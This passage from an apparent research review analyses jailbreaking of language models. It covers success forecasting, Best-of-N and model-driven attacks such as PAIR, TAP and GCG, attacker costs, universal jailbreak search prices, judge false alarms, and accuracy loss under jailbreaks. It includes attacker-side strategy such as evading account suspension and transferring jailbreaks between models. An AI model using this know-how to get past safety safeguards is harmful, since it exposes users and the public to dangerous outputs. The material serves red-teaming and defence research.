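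Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled responses and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

The method also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to refusals. An attacker who finds a new kind of variant is drawing from a different population, so a forecast based on the old one may be far too low.

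Measuring a tiny p by ordinary sampling is expensive. If p = 0.0001, there is a 95% chance that 500 responses will contain no harmful ones at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They altered the target model's hidden states to make it refuse less, sampled responses from the altered model, and corrected for how much more likely it was to produce them:

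p ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ hᵢ · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of responses, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge finds response xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. P and Q are the probabilities of xᵢ under the original and altered models. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and each harmful response is 5,000 times less likely under the original. Out of 500 responses, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001.

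The correction becomes unreliable unless the altered model writes the same kinds of harmful answers as the original would. The researchers therefore blended the two models' predictions, or let the altered model write only the opening and the original finish the response. On five open-weight models, the estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The researchers could check this only for fairly common failures, because they stopped direct sampling at 10,000 responses per request. Some of their estimates are far below one in a million, and the experiment did not confirm those.

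They also had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Rewording a request often changed p by several orders of magnitude. In one extreme example on the model Phi-4, p was about one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the most successful rewording. An estimate of p for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to p for its rewordings.

Importance sampling of this kind needs a copy of the model that the tester can alter. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. They looked for prompts that cause extremely long responses. Their program starts with the prompts that got the longest responses in a random sample, then generates similar prompts and keeps those that get even longer responses. If one in ten prompts passes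 at each of three stages, the probability of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, but the program never has to sample an event rarer than one in ten.

The method worked with as few as 200 responses and on commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But its prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models, not for estimating how often real users would see the behaviour. The method would also be hard to apply to jailbreaks because it relies on intermediate stages. Length provides these by increasing gradually, but most judges return only 1 or 0.

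### Can enough attempts break any request?

Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N "may eventually jailbreak any target request". Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of Jones and colleagues' work, makes the weaker claim that "given enough attempted jailbreaks, eventually one of them is likely to work". The weaker claim requires only one success on any request, while the stronger one covers every request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The stronger claim follows from this formula only if, for every request, the attempts are independent and p is above zero and stays the same throughout.

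The table shows what happens when each condition fails. In every row except the second, an attempt starts with an average success probability of 0.001.

| Situation | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conditions hold | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| One request in five has p = 0, the rest 0.001 | 8% | 51% | 80% |
| All attempts use one variant; one variant in ten has p = 0.01, the rest 0 | 6% | 10% | 10% |
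| Each failed attempt has a 1% chance of ending the search | 6% | 9% | 9% |

**Requests with no chance of success.** If a share π of the requests has p = 0, ASR@N cannot exceed 1 − π. Feng and colleagues extend SABER to this case by multiplying the whole formula by 1 − π. Results that level off in this way don't follow a simple power law. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared four kinds of attack and fitted success against the attacker's computing resources with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then flattens.

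A language model by itself rarely has p = 0. At temperature 1, the sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the model has some chance of writing any text. A true zero usually requires an addition such as a safety filter that always blocks the answer, or software that removes unlikely tokens before sampling. But a very small p is no more useful to an attacker than zero. If p is one in a trillion, 10,000 attempts have a one-in-100-million chance of success.

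No number of failed attempts can show whether a request is unbreakable or just very hard to break. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.0003. The requests that 10,000 variants failed to break in *Escaping Alignment* may be unbreakable by this method, or they may need 20,000 attempts.

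How often repeated attempts succeed depends heavily on the model. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times in its original wording, at temperature 1. At least one response was harmful for 99.5% of the requests on Llama 3.2 1B, 74.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, 63.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 27.1% on Phi-4 and 17.9% on Olmo 3 7B. An automatic judge graded the responses and had 10,000 chances per request to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one, so some of these successes are probably false.

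That result applies to resending the same text. A reworded request may have a much higher p, as it did in the experiment with Grok 3's rewordings. Because p depends on the attack as well as the request, a request that is practically unbreakable by one method may be easy to break by another.

**Attempts that are not independent.** In the third row of the table, the attacker picks one variant at random and resends it. Nine times out of ten, that variant never works, however often it is resent. If the attacker drew a new variant for every attempt, the chance of success would match the first row, even though the average p is the same in both cases. *Escaping Alignment* found a milder form of this effect. A few extra responses per variant helped about as much as the same number of new variants, but further responses helped less.

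In the extreme case, all N attempts are copies of one attempt and the curve is flat. Zhang and colleagues found this in their own experiment. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given request, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The target generated 100 responses to each request, but they differed only through small rounding effects in the software, so they amounted to a single attempt. The researchers reran everything at temperature 1 and now recommend checking what share of the responses to each request are distinct. In their corrected main experiments, that share was between 97 and 100%.

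Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A program that learns from earlier refusals, like the fuzzers described above, can raise p as it goes and succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Forecasts that assume independent attempts don't apply to such a program.

**Defences that react.** A provider may notice repeated harmful prompts and suspend the account. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the search in this way. However many attempts the attacker plans, the chance of ever succeeding is then

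p / (p + q − pq),

which is about 9% when p = 0.001 and q = 0.01. At that point q matters far more than N, and the attacker gains most by avoiding detection or by starting again with a new account.

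## What an attempt costs

Two attackers who each need 1,000 attempts may use very different amounts of resources. A "cheap" bypass can be one that takes little money, few calls to the target, little computing power, little time or little skill, and a method that uses less of one of these often uses more of another.

### The price of 1,000 attempts

Let w be the price of writing one variant, t the price of the target's response and j the price of judging it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one harmful answer is

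C = S + (w + t + j) / p,

where S is the labour of setting up the search. The attacker pays S once and can spread it over many requests.

Suppose someone runs such a search against the bookshop's chatbot. At illustrative prices, the model behind it costs $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, while a small model costs $0.10 and $0.40. Each prompt has 100 tokens and each response has 250. A judge model reads 2,000 tokens, because it needs grading instructions as well as the response, and returns a one-word verdict. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured similar lengths, with averages of 180 to 320 tokens for responses and 1,800 to 2,200 for judging. If a small attacker model writes the variants, it reads 100 tokens and writes 100 for each one.

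| Cost of 1,000 attempts | Rule, large judge | Small attacker model, large judge | Rule, small judge | Small attacker model, small judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing variants | $0.00 | $0.05 | $0.00 | $0.05 |
| Target calls | $2.75 | $2.75 | $2.75 | $2.75 |
| Judging | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | $7.75 | $7.80 | $2.95 | $3.00 |

Writing the variants accounts for at most 2% of the total cost. Premise 3 therefore holds in this example, but it has little effect on the cost. Replacing the attacker model with a free rule saves 5 cents, while replacing the large judge with a small one saves $4.80.

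The success probability, p, matters more than any of these prices. With a small judge, an answer costs about $3 on average if p is 0.001 and about $300 if p is 0.00001. An attacker model that cost ten times as much per variant but doubled p would reduce the average cost of an answer by about 40%.

Some expenses don't appear on a provider's invoice. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, 1,000 attempts produce ten false alarms. Paying someone $30 an hour to spend a minute checking each one adds $5, which is more than the target calls cost. Responses also take time to arrive, as they did with Gohil's fuzzer. At five seconds each, 1,000 responses take 83 minutes unless the attacker can request several at once. Detection could cost more than everything else. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of losing an account that costs $5 to replace, that adds an average of $50 per 1,000 attempts.

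### What $9 bought in 2024

Hughes and colleagues report in their appendix that Best-of-N with 100 attempts per request cost $8.66 on GPT-4o and succeeded on 49.4% of the requests. That cost covers the target's responses and the GPT-4o judge, but not the time people spent reading the flagged replies. On the cheapest targets, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

The $8.66 probably covered all 159 requests rather than one, though the appendix doesn't specify. According to the appendix, 1,000 attempts cost $32 on GPT-4o mini and $217 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Nearly all of this went on judging, and the same model judged both, so grading one response can hardly have cost seven times as much for Gemini. Each sum probably covers the whole set, and the program probably stopped retrying each request once it had an answer. Gemini refused for longer, so more requests needed further attempts.

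On that reading, the full runs of 10,000 attempts work out as follows.

| Target model | Cost of the run | Requests answered | Cost per request answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | $321 | 151 | $2 |
| GPT-4o | $866 | 141 | $6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $1,311 | 147 | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $1,352 | 124 | $11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $2,167 | 101 | $21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $3,428 | 79 | $43 |

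The $9 figure is probably too low. The costs in the appendix rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of rounds, as if the researchers had divided the bill for a full run evenly over its 10,000 rounds. But the early rounds cost the most, because most of the requests are still unanswered. Judging by the published success rates, the full run on GPT-4o took something like 275,000 attempts at about 0.3 cents each. Roughly 10,000 of those attempts fell in the first 100 rounds, which would have cost about $30.

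For a total of $30, the attack got answers to about 78 requests, or roughly 40 cents each. The next 62 or so took up to 10,000 attempts and cost about $13 each. A low average price for the easy half of a test set is therefore a poor guide to what a particular answer will cost.

### Eleven attacks with the same allowance

In August 2026, He and colleagues tested 11 published attacks, allowing each up to 100 calls to the target model per request and counting calls to the attacker model separately. Three of the attacks used small sets of hand-written templates, one was Best-of-N, and seven had an attacker model write or revise the prompts. The attacker model was Qwen2.5 7B, small enough to run on a single graphics card. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two GPT-OSS models and GPT-4o.

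On Llama 3.1 8B, whether Best-of-N or TAP did better depended on how many calls each was allowed. TAP is a model-driven attack that grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches. After 5 calls, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the HarmBench requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The final gap is only nine requests out of 200, but the averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench's requests show the same reversal. The table also includes PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising one prompt based on the target's responses.

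| Target calls | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 36.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% |

A comparison between two attack methods can favour either one if they are allowed different numbers of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP beats Best-of-N by 48 points when TAP gets 100 calls and Best-of-N gets 5, but Best-of-N wins by 35 points when those numbers are swapped. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out the same problem in comparisons of attacks that take several turns of conversation.

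Simple methods did well when every attack had the same number of calls. On HarmBench, Best-of-N averaged 81.3% over the five targets, ahead of six of the seven model-driven attacks. One set of eight hand-written templates reached 90.7% in at most eight calls. Neither used an attacker model. But someone had to write and test the templates, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out this labour, as well as token use and prices.

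Best-of-N, which relies on random changes, did much worse on newer models. In a smaller test with 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 7% of requests on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TAP succeeded on 50%, 12% and 43%. Best-of-N might have caught up with more calls, as it did on the older models. All the targets also ran at temperature 0, which removed one of Best-of-N's two sources of randomness. Still, the finding that simple methods are competitive comes mainly from tests on models from 2024 and 2025.

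No model-driven attack used both the fewest target-model calls and the fewest attacker-model calls at every success rate that He and colleagues checked. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B with the JailbreakBench requests, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request but 17.5 attacker calls on average, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it, because a filter checks that each rewrite still looks harmful. PAIR sends its drafts to the target and uses the responses to revise them, so it needs more target calls.

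ReNeLLM is cheaper at the illustrative prices above. Its ten extra attacker calls cost about 0.05 cents and save 3 cents in target calls. Real attacker prompts are longer than the 100 tokens assumed above, but they would have to be many times longer to make ReNeLLM more expensive.

### Calls, computation or money

He and colleagues prefer to measure cost in calls to the target model because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them. Each call also uses some of the attacker's quota and raises the risk of detection, even if the variant was free to generate.

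Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for computation instead. They take the idea from cryptography, where the strength of a system is its work factor, the amount of computing an adversary needs to break it. A language model with P parameters needs about 2PL arithmetic operations to process L tokens, so one attempt takes roughly

2 · (P_target · L_target + P_judge · L_judge + P_attacker · L_attacker)

operations. The last term is zero for an attack without an attacker model. For a target with 8 billion parameters and a response of 250 tokens, the first term comes to 4 trillion operations. A judge of the same size that reads 2,000 tokens needs 32 trillion.

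Counting operations can distinguish between attacks that have the same success rate. The researchers ran three kinds of attack on an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training, and all three succeeded on every HarmBench request within ten steps. To reach a 50% success rate, hand-written templates needed 9 trillion operations per request and PAIR needed 11 trillion. GCG, which uses the model's internals to choose an added string of text, needed 59 trillion. GCG looks no worse than the others when attacks are compared by number of steps, because that count leaves out the 128 candidate strings GCG tests in each step.

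The published totals can't include all of the judging. By the formula, a single judgement takes about 32 trillion operations at the reported lengths, which is more than either of the first two totals. Adding the judge's share to each total would shrink the ratios between the attacks but probably wouldn't change their ranking.

He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can calculate the number of operations for a commercial model, because its size is secret. They add that equal amounts of computation can involve very different numbers of calls to the target model. An older objection is that operation counts leave out work done beforehand. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero computation, and that attacks built on ready-made templates similarly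 hide the work that went into them. It also argues that such templates quickly lose their value, since developers are likely to patch them.

The best unit depends on where the target runs. If attackers run an open-weight model themselves, computation is the main constraint, though a weak one. Ehghaghi and colleagues' template and PAIR runs took half an hour to an hour on one graphics card for 200 requests with up to ten attempts each. If the card rents for $1 an hour, an attempt costs a small fraction of a cent. On a commercial service, the provider runs the model and charges by the token, so calls and money matter more.

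### Refining one prompt or sampling many

The choice of unit also affects whether an attacker should put effort into improving a prompt or collecting more responses. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared the two by how much computation they use. They tested five attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests. Each attack refines a prompt step by step, and the researchers saved the prompt from each step and sampled many responses to it.

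One step of refinement took 35 to 392 times as much computation as sampling one 256-token response. Yet the usual practice was to refine for hundreds of steps and sample a single response at the end. Refining much less and sampling 100 to 200 responses reached the same harmfulness with the least computation, in some cases about 100 times less than the usual practice. For the same amount of computation, more sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

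When the researchers tested the prompt from each refinement step separately, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on the prompts they had started with. An attack that samples a response at every step can therefore appear to be improving its prompts when it is mostly getting more chances to succeed. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals and did not make the answers more harmful when the model complied.

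Refinement still reached a higher success rate than sampling alone, but it took far more computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 responses to the plain requests gave a success rate of 65%. After 250 steps of a GCG variant, 50 responses were enough for 84%. Each step took as much computation as generating 92 responses, so the 250 steps took as much as generating 23,000.

The advice changes when effort is measured in calls to the target model. Sampling 200 responses takes 200 calls, while an attacker who refines a prompt privately may need only a few. Beyer and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of their attacks need access to the target's internals. Their results therefore apply best to models that attackers can run on their own hardware.

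An attacker faces a similar choice between trying new variants and requesting more responses to the same one. *Escaping Alignment* proves that if every response costs the same, an attacker should never resend a variant, because a fresh one is always at least as likely to produce a first success. But a repeat can take less computation, since the server can process the prompt once and write several responses to it. In one fitted example, the best number of responses per variant was about 4 if processing a prompt took as much computation as writing a response, and about 9 if it took four times as much.

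An attacker may also be able to find jailbreaks on one model and use them on another. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) ran its search entirely on open-weight models, then sent 40 of the successful prompts, unchanged, to five commercial models. The prompts succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

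This weakens the argument that the search is limited by how few calls an attacker can make to the target, because the final target's provider never sees the failed attempts. However, the 40 prompts were the ones that had produced the most harmful responses on GPT-OSS-120B, so they may have come from the easier requests. Transfer can also fail. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings of text on a model with half a billion parameters, and these strings succeeded on only 15% of requests on an 8-billion-parameter model. The success rate soon levelled off, so more computation would probably not have helped.

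### The price of a universal jailbreak

The costs so far are mostly for getting one answer to one request. A universal jailbreak costs more to find, but the attacker can reuse it. In the formula, the cost of finding it becomes part of S, and p is high for every later request.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated this cost in dollars for four leading models in July 2026. The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and used a program to combine them at random into 1,000 variants. They called a variant universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

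To save money, the researchers first tested each variant on only eight requests per area. Variants that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 other requests, and those that passed that round were tested on the full 72. An attacker can do the same, so most failed variants cost far less than a complete test.

The search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either model this way would probably cost more than $14,000. The announcement describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area, but the technical report's count includes any variant that is universal in at least one area.

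These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the labour of collecting the techniques and building the program. The researchers present them as a way to compare models, not as an estimate of what an attacker would pay. They did not check whether the answers were correct.

In the same study, an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations of the techniques used in the random variants. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random variants. Finding one universal jailbreak therefore took about 12 times as many random variants as expert ones on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. On these two models, testing more random variants could make up for a lack of skill. On the two stronger models, neither approach found any universal jailbreaks.

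Experts using more flexible methods have succeeded where this search failed. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, with either random or expert-chosen combinations. But AISI developed one for cyberattack requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from the model's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A likely reason is that FAR.AI's test excluded any method that changes its prompts in response to the target, while a person can study each refusal and invent something new.

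At an illustrative $100 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $600. In the earlier example, where p is 0.001, a blind search costs $3 per answer, so $600 would buy 200 separate answers. The expert is therefore cheaper only for someone who wants more than 200. If p is 0.00001, the expert is cheaper after two answers.

The time experts need to find a jailbreak varies greatly even within one product. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI needed about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company has put into its defences, some of which cover only one type of request. AISI's staff are specialists who work with the companies they test, and they expect a novice would take far longer.

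## What counts as a successful bypass

The costs in the previous section depend on the attacker knowing when a search has succeeded (premise 4). But people use "success" to mean at least four different things. Suppose that in the novel the niece killed the professor.

| Meaning of success | What happens at the bookshop |
| --- | --- |
| The model doesn't refuse | The chatbot chats about the professor's library |
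| The answer is harmful | The chatbot gives away an ending, but wrongly names the gardener |
| The answer is correct and useful | The chatbot names the niece |
| The prompt works again | The chatbot names the niece when someone resends the same prompt |

Most published success rates measure one of the first two.

### Non-refusal and harmful answers

Early studies often used a keyword check, which searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this check can be misleading. When they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, the responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

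Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether a response refuses and rate how specific and convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

StrongREJECT scores a refusal as 0. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. On 1,361 responses, the keyword check's scores averaged 0.48 above human ratings, while StrongREJECT's averaged only 0.01 above. HarmBench's judge model did about as well as StrongREJECT.

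Nguyen and colleagues found that the translation attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword check, but only 2.7% according to a model using the StrongREJECT criteria. The gap is partly because the target model often translated the request back into English instead of answering it, as Vicuna did in 31 of the 50 final responses they read.

Their third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, higher than the StrongREJECT judge did. But it was stricter on an attack that sets the request in a science-fiction story, finding no successes where the StrongREJECT judge found a 37.3% success rate. The experiment can't show which judge was right because it has no human labels for the individual responses.

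*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes two responses that were wrongly counted as jailbreaks. A model asked for an advertisement telling children to eat laundry detergent instead wrote a warning to parents, which a keyword check counted as a jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal. Another model, asked how to exploit hacked devices, began with "Certainly" but explained how to investigate a hack, and a language-model judge counted this as a jailbreak. For one attack, changing only the judge model raised the measured success rate from 6% to 88%.

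Their own method gives a model only the response and has it infer the request. A model then compares this reconstruction with five decoys, which are requests for something slightly different, and the response counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction matches the original request in most of the comparisons. The chatbot's remarks about the library would lead to "Describe the professor's house", which doesn't match. This method reduced the gap between judge models from 82 percentage points to 12, but it misses some real jailbreaks because a complete answer, such as "The niece", can be too brief to reveal the question.

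### How repetition multiplies a judge's errors

A judge that rarely mistakes a failed attempt for a bypass can still do so at least once for most requests if the search tries many variants of each. The chance of at least one false positive follows the same formula as the chance of a real success, with the judge's false-positive rate in place of p.

| False alarms per safe response | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
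| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A judge that correctly classifies 99.9% of safe responses would therefore report a jailbreak for 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts each, even if the target never complied. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Real judges tend to misclassify particular kinds of response, so some requests would get many false alarms and others none.

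False alarms raise the measured success rate if nobody checks them, which is why Hughes and colleagues had people read the flagged responses in the Best-of-N experiments. But rejecting a false alarm doesn't recover the real successes that the search would have found later, and the loss can be large. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a real success and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the program stops at the first flag. Half of the searches will end at a false alarm, so the success rate after review levels off at 50%, however many attempts are allowed. If the program had continued after each false alarm, 10,000 attempts per request would have broken nearly every request.

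*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often flagged responses are really harmful. The researchers ran five attacks, including Best-of-N, on four open-weight models and had people rate 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The raters found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong categories, but the counts are clear.)

A judge can do well in testing, as StrongREJECT did in 2024, and still be wrong about most of the responses it flags in a long search, because the search produces so many safe responses. If 10,000 responses include 5 harmful ones, and the judge catches all 5 but wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest, about 20 of its 25 flags (80%) will be wrong.

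The researchers then found that four other judges did little better than guessing on a selection of these responses, half of which were harmful. This matters to an attacker who hopes that a second judge will catch the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't apply to judges in general, because the test left out every response that the first judge had recognised as safe. Even when the judges agreed with each other, they were sometimes wrong.

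False alarms inflated Best-of-N's success rate the most. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards. People had checked the successes that Hughes and colleagues reported, so this doesn't undermine their published rates. It is more of a concern for later comparisons that used an automatic judge, such as the one in which He and colleagues ranked Best-of-N above six of seven model-driven attacks.

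*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, ten flags would include at least one real success 92% of the time. But flags for a single request aren't independent, and if the target never complies with the request, all ten will be wrong.

Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling many responses, and they found that this advice still held after they corrected for false alarms. Most of their successful runs contained several harmful responses, so one mistaken verdict seldom decided the result. False alarms are most damaging when a search flags only one response after thousands of refusals, as can happen with a well-defended model.

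The judge's own randomness adds to the problem. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges assess the same responses ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge, not the target. Verdicts at temperature 0 are repeatable but can still be wrong. The test was small, with ten requests in each run.

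### Whether the prompt works again

Hughes and colleagues took the text prompts that had produced a jailbreak and sent each one 100 more times. The table shows how often they worked again.

| Target model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
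| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

These figures are a better guide than the averages elsewhere in the paper, which range from 20 to 32% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness and does not discover reliable jailbreaks, but the results are also too good to be pure luck. If every variant of a request had the same 0.1% chance of success, a search would still succeed eventually, but the successful prompt would work again only once in 1,000 tries. If instead one variant in 200 had a 20% chance and the others had none, a fresh variant would still succeed 0.1% of the time on average, but one that had already succeeded would do so again one time in five.

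The measured rates look much more like the second case. Some of the effect may come from easy requests, for which many variants work well. But a search that ends with a prompt that works one time in five has probably found an unusually good variant, even if chance determined which attempt revealed it.

For someone who needs a single answer, the prompt's reliability hardly matters once they have the answer, because they can save it. If they want another version, a prompt that works one time in five takes five tries on average, and 14 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. Reliability matters more to someone who wants to share the prompt, or to a developer trying to reproduce the fault. It also matters in a long task. If the prompt has to work again at each of ten steps, with the same one-in-five success rate, the chance of finishing without a retry is about one in ten million. With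 retries, the ten steps take about 50 attempts on average, which is still feasible if the attacker can recognise each success.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can overcome a refusal and still make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues found early evidence of this by applying 37 jailbreak methods to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in its scores had to come from reduced ability rather than unwillingness to answer. They also tested GPT-4o on ordinary exam questions with the methods applied. In both tests, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

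An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. When Souly and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 37 methods for each request, the average scores on three safety-trained models were between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1. This selection also tends to pick responses that the judge scored too high, so their true quality was probably somewhat lower.

All of the scores for harmful requests came from a language model's opinion of the answer. To measure accuracy directly, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers, including 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology. They made models refuse these subjects, either through instructions or through further training, then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

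(accuracy before − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy before,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model gets 90% of the questions right before and 45% under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

The tax, meaning the share of accuracy lost under a jailbreak, was highest for PAIR, an attack in which a model keeps revising the prompt. It reached about 92% on school maths. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of these problems right, so a tax that high would leave it with roughly 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. There was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

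In another test, the researchers reworded maths problems to sound criminal, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of them, but accuracy under the jailbreaks fell by as much as 26%. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly worked out that one worker earned 20 kilograms more cargo than another. When the cargo was changed to contraband and a jailbreak overcame the refusal, the model gave a detailed calculation but the wrong answer, 7 kilograms.

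A follow-up from Anthropic found a much smaller loss of capability in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models answering harmless biology questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Opus lost only about 2% under one automated attack, which finds a string of text to place before the question. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

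This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found no such improvement across Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference. Of the 28 in the Anthropic study, 19 put the question into a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. PAIR and TAP had some of the highest jailbreak taxes in 2025, perhaps because they have a model rewrite the question, which can lose part of it. None of the 28 jailbreaks did this, so the new results don't show that stronger models have overcome that problem.

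Zhu and colleagues' tests may also understate the tax for an attacker. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the most accurate, which an attacker could identify only by knowing the right answers. The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a task with many steps.

Neither study tested the random character changes used in Best-of-N. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text reduced accuracy more, which suggests that a few misspellings would reduce it only slightly. Heavier scrambling could still make a model misread the question.

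### Partial and wrong answers

Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes because even a fragment of harmful information can be misused. Someone who already knows most of a procedure may need only the missing part, and an attacker can combine fragments from several responses. A success rate that counted only complete answers would underestimate the help available to a knowledgeable attacker.

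A small loss of accuracy can matter a great deal to someone who depends on the model for everything. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the whole procedure is right 36% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the accuracy of each step to 88%, that figure falls to 8%.

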